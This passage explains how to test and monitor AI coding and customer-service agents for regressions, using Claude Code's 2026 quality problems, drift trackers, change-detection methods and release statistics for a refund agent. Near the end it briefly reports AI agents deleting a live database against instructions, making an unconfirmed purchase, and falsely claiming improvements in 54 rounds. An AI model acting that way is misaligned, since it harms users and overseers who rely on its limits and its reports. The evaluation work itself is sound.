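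Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default. It announced the change on screen, but most users kept the new default, and Anthropic reversed it after complaints. The tests had detected the loss in capability, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. InfoQ's statement that internal testing failed to catch any of the three problems is therefore not quite right for this one.

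The second change was meant to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for earlier edits are available at each step. Anthropic's servers also store the processed text of a conversation temporarily to avoid processing it again at every step. The stored copy is gone after an hour without activity, and Anthropic decided to shorten the text at that point by removing old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the program also removed all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it was doing so. The repeated removals also stopped the servers from reusing their stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

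The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length.

### Why internal tests missed the bug and the prompt

The bug appeared only in sessions that a user had left for over an hour and then resumed. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find, one by hiding it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

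This was ordinary use for some customers, although Anthropic calls it a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 sessions he had left open and estimated that he prompted more in old sessions than in new ones. He is only one heavy user, but a test suite in which every session runs without a break would not test the way he usually works.

Anthropic tested the length limits for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, it removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Its account omits the name of the evaluation and the number of runs. With many evaluations, one may well show a drop by chance, although a drop in both models makes that less likely. Withdrawing two sentences of a prompt is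 a small change, so weak evidence was enough to justify it.

### Why the complaints looked like ordinary variation

Users could have very different experiences on the same day. The first change did not affect users who had manually set the effort to high, and the second did not affect those who finished each job in one sitting. Anthropic began investigating in early March but had trouble distinguishing the reports from the usual mix of praise and complaints.

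An average over all users would also have hidden much of the damage. Suppose a fifth of sessions resume after a long pause, and the bug lowers success in those sessions from 70% to 60%. Overall success falls by only 2 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, an engineer would need about 8,400 sessions from before the change and as many from after it. An engineer who thought to examine resumed sessions separately would need only about 350 of them from each period, or about 1,750 sessions of all kinds per period.

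### What a test could have caught

If "3%" means 3 percentage points, a standard benchmark could have detected the prompt's effect. For 500 tasks and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes, the sample-size formula for repeated passes gives about four full passes per version, or 2,000 runs of each. If it means 3% of a score of 70%, the drop is 2.1 points and the number of passes doubles to about eight. Both calculations assume that short messages lower scores on the benchmark as much as they did in Anthropic's evaluation.

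A benchmark whose runs never pause for an hour would not reveal the reasoning bug, however many times it was repeated. A tester would have to interrupt some runs, wait or move the computer's clock forward, and then continue. The tester could then detect the bug without measuring success, by counting the blocks of reasoning that the program sends to the model. In a correct version the count falls once after the pause and then grows again, while in the faulty version it stays at one. A single run would be enough if it used the version of the program that customers had. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use that version and to run broad evaluations for every change to the prompt.

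Anthropic later gave its automated code reviewer the change that introduced the bug, along with all the related code. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This test covered only one known bug, so it doesn't measure how many false warnings the reviewer would raise in normal use.

### The August 2025 faults

The model's servers can also cause a decline. From 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August 2025, a faulty update to the software that runs Claude Opus 4.1 lowered the quality of some of its answers. Users got malformed replies and failed tool calls. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, calculated that the problem lasted 56.5 hours and considered the case notable because complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. According to the copy of Anthropic's notice in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), the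 company announced the problem on 29 August, more than a day after it had ended for Opus 4.1. IsDown, which tracks service failures, lists the incident as minor. It gives the length as about nine hours because it counts the time the notice was open.

In September, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three server faults from that period. One, whose dates match those of the Opus 4.1 notice, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Another sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server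 as the first, so a few customers had bad service for hours while most had normal service.

The third fault was in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's chips. It could remove the most probable token from consideration. Whether this happened depended on the batch size and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

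Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A benchmark that grades only the final result would give full credit to an agent that wrote a broken line, noticed the error and repaired it. Counting broken lines would be a more sensitive measure. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters.

The company also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Those evaluations might not have revealed the following spring's problems, because an evaluation that sends requests directly to the model's servers bypasses the Claude Code program.

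The same model's reliability varied by supplier. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock, while it stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The nonsense tokens did not appear on either service. A shop running its refund agent on Vertex AI would probably not have noticed a problem.

### Daily public trackers

The September account prompted the company MarginLab to test Claude Code every day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the company runs 50 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro in the same program that customers use. Because this tests the whole product, it could reveal a changed prompt as well as a changed model.

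The tracker's weakness is its sample size. To count as significant, a change must reach about 13.8 points over one day (50 runs), 4.8 points over a week (350 runs) or 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 runs). The length limits in Claude Code lasted four days, or 200 runs, for which the threshold would be about 7 points, so the tracker was unlikely to detect a 3-point drop. The lower reasoning effort lasted nearly five weeks, long enough for the tracker to detect a drop of that size.

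A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News objected that these thresholds seem to allow for chance in only one of the two scores being compared. For two periods of equal length, correcting this would multiply each threshold by √2, giving 19.5 points for a single day. A second error makes the thresholds too high. The tracker appears to repeat the same 50 tasks, which removes the variation between tasks from the comparison. If the ICC is 0.5, as it was for one of the agents in the KTH experiment, the two errors cancel exactly. At an ICC of 0.7, the daily threshold should be about 10.7 points.

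In late January 2026 the tracker appeared to show a decline. An engineer from the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that a fault was introduced into the scaffold on 26 January and that the team removed it on the 28th. This supports the users who had noticed a change, but the tracker makes only 100 runs in two days, so the fault doesn't show that the whole decline was real. One of SWE-bench's creators recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. In another Hacker News comment, the tracker's developer appears to have put the API price of its 50 daily runs at $100 to $150. At that rate, the recommended test would cost between $3,000 and $9,000 a day.

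A second tracker, *Did They Nerf Claude?*, tests Claude models on 50 difficult science questions twice a day through Claude Code. Answering them takes few tool calls and no long session, so the test would miss most of what went wrong in the spring. Its developer also removed 21 sets of results in which usage caps or partial server failures interrupted the test. Removing them makes sense for tracking what the model knows, but a customer would count those interruptions as part of the service.

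### Testing whether a hosted model has changed

It's much cheaper to ask whether a model has changed at all than whether it has become worse. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers collect several replies in each of two periods and calculate

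S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|

where ā_i and b̄_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods and n is the number of different tokens. They then shuffle the replies between the periods many times. If S is larger than almost all of the shuffled values, the model has probably changed.

In tests on small open models, the method detected some changes as small as one step of further training. Across all the changed models, it gave a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a method based on algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with this method and $332 with the algebra questions.

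The researchers then monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for over four months and found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Most of the monitored models were open, but open models also changed more often. The provider totals imply about one change per model per year for open models and one every four years for models on OpenAI, xAI and Azure, though the second rate is based on only three changes. None of the providers the researchers asked confirmed the details, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

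Someone who downloads an open model can keep it unchanged, but a customer who rents the same model from a hosting company depends on how that company runs it. The number of detected changes ranged from nine in about four years of combined observation at Fireworks to none in nearly two years at Hyperbolic. These hosts offered different models, so the counts can't be used to rank them. A change also isn't necessarily a decline in quality; in one case, the provider seems to have altered only how it converts tokens to text.

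*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes in a hosted model from its text output alone. This is useful because only 23% of the hosted models that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned log probabilities. The method looks for prompts where two candidates for the first token of the reply tie for the top score. To find them, the researchers send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get different replies. If an update then moves one of the tied scores by 0.01, the odds between the tokens hardly shift at a temperature of 1, but at 0.001 they become about 22,000 to 1, so a prompt that used to give two different replies gives only one. The researchers found such prompts for most of the 131 hosted models they tried, and estimate that the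 method costs one-thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

Neither method would have explained the complaints about Claude Code if the tester had sent the prompts to Anthropic's API, which was working normally. Intermittent faults are also hard to catch. When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, a monitor sending one request an hour would have had an 82% chance of missing the fault for a day. Larger samples help. *You've Changed* (2025) compares large samples of a model's text using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the biggest gap between two distributions, and can detect a change in how work is divided between two models.

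### How teams check their own agents

Most teams don't seem to have a fixed test they could repeat. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 agents in live or pilot use. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. In the survey, 74% of the 31 respondents who answered the question said that people check the agent's output, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 86%. The researchers collected the data between April and November 2025, largely through their own professional networks, and the sample didn't include teams that had abandoned their agents.

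The teams knew that model changes could cause problems. One kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrades broke its workflows. Many teams limited potential damage in advance, and 68% of the surveyed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

Human checks could also serve as a monitor if the team records them. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, where the aim is to raise an alarm soon after a change without raising too many when nothing has happened. The classic method, CUSUM, resembles the sequential test for upgrades but never accepts a version for good. Suppose a member of the shop's staff checks every refund, and the shop again wants to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. After each refund the running total becomes

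S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t)

where x_t is +0.69 for a failure and −0.12 for a success, as before. With an alarm at 4, the shop would learn of the fall after roughly 75 refunds, and would have a false alarm about once in 1,700. Moving the alarm to 5 lengthens the delay to about 95 refunds and makes false alarms three times rarer.

An alarm doesn't identify the cause. The total could rise because the provider changed something or because customers started sending harder requests after Christmas. Repeating a fixed set of old requests would help separate these two causes, since those requests don't get harder.

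### Missing control groups

Users of a hosted product rarely have an unchanged copy to compare it with. The most detailed outside evidence on Claude Code came from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session records containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that the agent had begun to edit files sooner, with less research beforehand. She also reported a 67% fall in the depth of the model's thinking by late February, before any of the three changes had begun.

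Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that a February update had hidden the model's thinking from the saved records without reducing it. Opus 4.6 was released that same month, with a new mode in which the model sets how long it thinks. Comparing January with March therefore mixes the effects of a new model, a new setting and a change in what the records contain. The order of reading and editing is better evidence than the amount of visible thinking, because the tool calls stayed in the records. However, it could still have changed because the model or Laurenzo's work changed.

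The companies have better data than outsiders and decide how much of it to publish. Fortune (2026) expected Anthropic's April account to strengthen suspicion that the company was short of computing power. Anthropic denies ever lowering quality on purpose, but outsiders can't check this. It has also had to correct early statements. *Model output quality* (2025), a series of Anthropic status notices, first listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected by what appears to be the compiler fault, but a week later reported that the company had been unable to reproduce the fault on that model. Both of these detailed accounts come from Anthropic, but this doesn't mean that its products fail more often than others, since a company that publishes nothing leaves no such record.

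A developer can release a change gradually and compare the users who have it with a control group of users who don't. Anthropic now plans gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality. Customers can sometimes make a weaker version of this comparison. In March 2026, a team could have run the same tasks with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and in its own simple scaffold that called the API. If only the Claude Code results had worsened, the team would have had good reason to suspect the product rather than the model.

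## Using the figures to decide on a release

The shop now has an average success rate for its refund agent, a pass^k score, some robustness ratios and a comparison with the old version. It still has to decide whether the agent may issue refunds, and whether staff should check them first. Which figure matters most depends on how the shop will use the agent and how serious a failure would be.

### The dispute over pass^k

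Pass@1 measures success at the first attempt, as the coding benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed standard for testing agents, argues that pass^k is the right measure because agents in production have to succeed at the first attempt without supervision, but that requirement doesn't justify choosing pass^k. The protocol's example is an agent with a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of about 34%. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task gets those scores (1 − 0.3³ and 0.7³), and a customer with one attempt would get the right result 70% of the time.

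The case against pass@k is stronger. Brooker argued in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (January 2026) that a large enough k makes anything look good. A 20-sided die that "passes" on only one face has a pass@100 of 99.4%. People who get one good result from ten tries with an agent aren't satisfied, and the shop's customers can't choose the best of several refunds. This is a good reason to reject pass@k for such work, but it doesn't settle whether to use pass@1 or pass^k.

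If every customer brings a different request, the expected number of failures among n customers is n(1 − μ), where μ is the agent's average success rate. Agents A and B both average 60%, so each would fail about 400 of the next 1,000 customers, even though A's pass^4 is far higher. If the requests are independent draws from the same mix, the typical fluctuation around 400 is also the same for both agents. A shop with customers like these should compare agents by pass@1.

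### When consistency matters anyway

Some jobs recur. If the agent checks the day's refunds against the bank statement every night, with a 98% chance of success each time, it has only a 55% chance of getting through 30 nights without an error. The right measure here is pass^30 for that one task.

Recurring requests can also make a consistent agent riskier. If a faulty batch of lamps leads 50 customers to send the same request, agent A gets all 50 right or all 50 wrong, while agent B gets about 30 right.

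Customers with the same claim may also be owed the same answer. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves three out of five identical refund requests. At that rate, two customers with the same claim would get different answers 48% of the time. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which several of the same researchers sent to the US standards agency, calls this a legal risk. It cites a 2024 ruling that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's advice. That case concerned wrong advice to one customer, not unequal treatment, so it supports the general point about liability more than the one about consistency.

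Long jobs are harder to classify. If a job has 20 steps and each succeeds 98% of the time independently, the whole job succeeds 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Consistency helps when the steps repeat the same operation, such as correcting the same error in 20 orders. An agent that always handles the same 98% of error types correctly would finish 98% of such jobs. That benefit disappears when the steps all differ. An agent that never fails on 19 steps but succeeds on the twentieth only 60% of the time also averages 98% per step, yet finishes 60% of jobs. The shop should measure the success rate of the whole job instead of multiplying the rates for each step.

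Finally, failures do less damage if they occur on tasks that someone can recognise and give to a person. OpenAI published figures of this kind in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. A manager with these figures can give the inference work to people.

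A high consistency score doesn't guarantee that anyone can predict which tasks an agent will fail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Its results were consistent on about two-thirds of the tasks, but a manager could not have told from a task's length which third it belonged to.

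### When variation helps

Variation is useful when a reliable checker can pick out a good attempt. Brooker allows this exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no person in the loop. Given four attempts at each request, agent B produces at least one correct result 97% of the time, while agent A stays at 60%. The attempts must have no lasting effects, so the approach works for drafts or code changes but not for payments.

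The checker's mistakes limit the benefit. Suppose it accepts every correct result but also 10% of wrong ones, and the agent tries up to four times until the checker accepts something:

| | Correct result accepted | Wrong result accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| Agent B | 92% | 6% | 2% |

Retries make agent A's results worse. They never fix a request that A always gets wrong, but they give the checker four chances to accept a wrong answer. With a single attempt, only 4% of A's requests would end in an accepted wrong answer.

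Agents are poor judges of their own work. Jarmak cites an experiment in which an agent claimed to have improved its work in all 54 rounds, although 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative. Accepting every claim left the result 19% below the agent's best.

### How much testing a threshold takes

A threshold has to specify how often the agent must succeed, and some well-known figures use a success rate that no shop would accept. METR's headline measure, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours.

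Stricter levels give much shorter times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the length at any success level p as

H_p = H_50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where H_50 is the length at 50% and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, before a correction to the method in March. If the same curve held at 99%, the length would be about nine seconds. That is an extrapolation and not a measurement. METR doesn't report a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

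High success rates are expensive to demonstrate for any agent. If an agent's true failure rate is f, it gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. At a failure rate of 1%, it would get through 300 runs only 4.9% of the time. A clean record over 300 runs therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general the limit is about 3/n:

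| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

At $10 a run, the runs in the last two rows would cost about $30,000 and $3 million. No number of runs without a failure can prove that failure is impossible. Similarly, Milletarì and Kundu point out that an agent that never solves a task in testing may still have some chance of solving it.

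A rule that allows no failures will also reject many good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, completes 300 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. A perfect agent passes just as rarely if the grader wrongly fails 0.5% of its runs. Allowing one failure while keeping the same limit and confidence raises the number of runs required to about 473.

The runs also have to be independent. For an agent like A, ten runs of each of 30 requests count as only 30 runs, and the limit rises from 1% to 9.5%. Jarmak warns that even when every setting is fixed, runs can share a cache or be affected by the same temporary problem at the provider.

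The limit holds only for conditions like those in the test. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition doesn't transfer easily to general agents, which may encounter any web page, tool or instruction, so there is no fixed mix of tasks over which to calculate a failure rate. A refund agent has a narrower job, and the shop can sample requests from its own records, though a sample from October won't represent the returns that follow Christmas.

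### Severity and human review

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a pilot to production, with stricter levels for agents that act alone. In its response, Princeton University adds that a chatbot handling money needs higher minimums than an internal research assistant. It expects autonomous work that could damage critical infrastructure or public safety to require 99.9% to 99.999%, the same range as in the researchers' essay, but gives no numbers for an ordinary shop.

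The shop can work out its own from the cost of mistakes. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose calculating the net value of a whole system per request, which in money terms is

net value = value of correct results − costs of running, retries and review − Σ p_k L_k

where p_k is the probability of failure type k and L_k is the damage it does. Suppose a correct refund saves the shop $5 of staff time, a run costs 10 cents and a wrong refund costs $60. A quick check by staff costs $2 and corrects 90% of the mistakes. The net value per request is then:

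| Agent's failure rate | No check | Staff check every refund |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.65 | $2.58 |
| 1% | $4.25 | $2.84 |

Checking every refund is worthwhile if the agent fails more than about 3.4% of the time. That threshold depends heavily on staff catching 90% of the mistakes, and staff who see one mistake in 100 refunds may well catch a smaller share than staff who see one in ten. Review also protects the customer only if it happens before the refund is sent.

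The same calculation should include the system the agent would replace. If the shop's staff get 2% of refunds wrong, requiring 99.9% accuracy from the agent could lead the shop to reject one that makes fewer mistakes than its staff. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, only 39% of respondents compared their agents with existing software or human work, and 26% reported that no meaningful baseline existed.

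Some harms, such as showing one customer another's personal data, can't sensibly be given a monetary value. Abbas and colleagues leave these out of the sum and set a maximum probability for each. Testing alone can rarely show that an agent meets such a limit, since confirming a limit of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs in which the harm never occurs. Removing the agent's ability to cause the harm is usually cheaper. They give the example of an assistant that may draft a refund explanation but can't issue the refund without a separate check. Similarly, a payment system that rejects any refund larger than the original price will stop an overpayment whatever the model does. The Princeton response describes ways to undo an action as especially important when nobody checks it in advance.

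### Whether the scores predict failures after release

Basing a release decision on these figures assumes that test results are informative about live performance. Rabanser and colleagues examine this assumption in an appendix on three real incidents. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and New York City's chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The researchers match each incident to relevant metrics and conclude that testing could have identified all three weaknesses before release.

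This argument relies on hindsight, with no tests run on the three agents. With twelve metrics available, almost any failure will match one of them. The appendix also has no comparison group of agents that scored badly but caused no incident.

Two of the appendix's matches between incidents and metrics look doubtful. According to the Princeton response, the New York chatbot gave ten journalists different and incorrect answers to the same question, and the appendix suggests that low outcome consistency would have exposed this. But the study's formula counts only success or failure, so ten different wrong answers would get a perfect score of 1. The appendix also suggests that Operator's steps would have varied between runs, but an agent that never asks for confirmation could follow the same steps every time and get a perfect consistency score. The safety metrics fit both incidents better because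 they check directly for broken rules.

Jarmak's review of 164 scholarly works found good support for using repeated runs to measure agents. It found no evidence that a team's own test set predicts reliability in production, and no way to convert a public benchmark score into a live success rate. The closest evidence in favour is the ShopGym experiment, in which agents' average success rate in copies of three online shops closely matched their rate in the real shops. That supports using realistic copies to test average success, but the experiment didn't test whether pass^k or a robustness ratio predicts performance in production.

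Other evidence suggests that benchmark levels transfer badly to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths at 80% success and found that METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough, because Naam derived the METR-style figures from a general index of capability. The tasks also differ, since METR's are self-contained and clearly specified, while real work often isn't.

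A proper study would record many agents' scores before release, count their failures afterwards, and check whether accuracy, consistency and robustness together predict those failures better than accuracy alone. A single company could start with its own releases, and about 30 would give it an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between a test score and the live failure rate.

### A release test for the refund agent

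Until such studies exist, a release test has to combine measured facts with judgement. The shop could build one from these parts:

| Part | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 300 different past requests, one run each | Statistics, once the shop has chosen a 1% limit; the limit is a judgement |
| 30 common or costly requests, ten runs each | Experiments on run-to-run variation; the number ten is a judgement |
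| 100 requests with faults and format changes from the shop's own logs | Experiments show that such changes can cause failures, but not which ones best predict live failures |
| The old version, rerun on everything | Statistics, and measured variation in unchanged agents |
| A pass mark set in advance | Judgement |
| Gradual release beside the old version | Statistics; the value of the live measures is a judgement |

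The comparison takes 700 runs of each version, or 1,400 in total, and would cost $140 at 10 cents a run or $14,000 at $10 a run. If the two versions get different results on 10% of the 300 past requests, the shop has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5 points. Smaller drops would probably go unnoticed until the gradual release.

Jarmak suggests starting much smaller, with five to ten completed tasks whose results a program can check. That's enough to catch a badly broken version. But ten clean runs on ten different tasks only rule out a failure rate above 26%, so the shop shouldn't use such a small set to justify letting the agent act alone.

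The choice to test on the shop's own requests rests mostly on judgement, but it is reasonable because results vary so much between kinds of work. *AlphaEval* (2026) built 94 tasks from companies' real requirements, and average scores ranged from 30.0 in human resources to 62.0 in technology research. Jarmak recommends adding a case whenever a live failure reveals a gap in the test set, and keeping the old cases unchanged so that scores remain comparable.

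She recommends choosing k for the repeated requests based on the consequences of one failure, the variation in a pilot and the budget. The old version has to run again because its stored score may have come from different servers or tools. If the old version now fails tasks it used to pass, she advises stopping the release until someone finds out why. She also wants the pass mark recorded before the first run so that nobody can adjust it to suit a favoured version. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives similar advice, with a separate minimum for each metric and no combined score.

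Someone should also read a sample of the runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that a pass/fail result can miss problems with output quality. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents in which a simulated test of outcomes is followed by a separate inspection of every decision in the same runs. The inspection is needed because an agent can reach the right result and still break a policy in its replies.

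A version that passes then handles part of the live traffic while the old version handles the rest. This gives the shop the control group that Claude Code's users lacked. *CARE* compares customer satisfaction between the two versions and treats transfers to staff as a secondary signal, since handing over a case is sometimes the right decision. The shop also has to check the refund payments themselves, because a customer who receives $600 instead of $60 may report high satisfaction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong payments from 2% to 4%, it would need to check about 1,140 refunds from each version.
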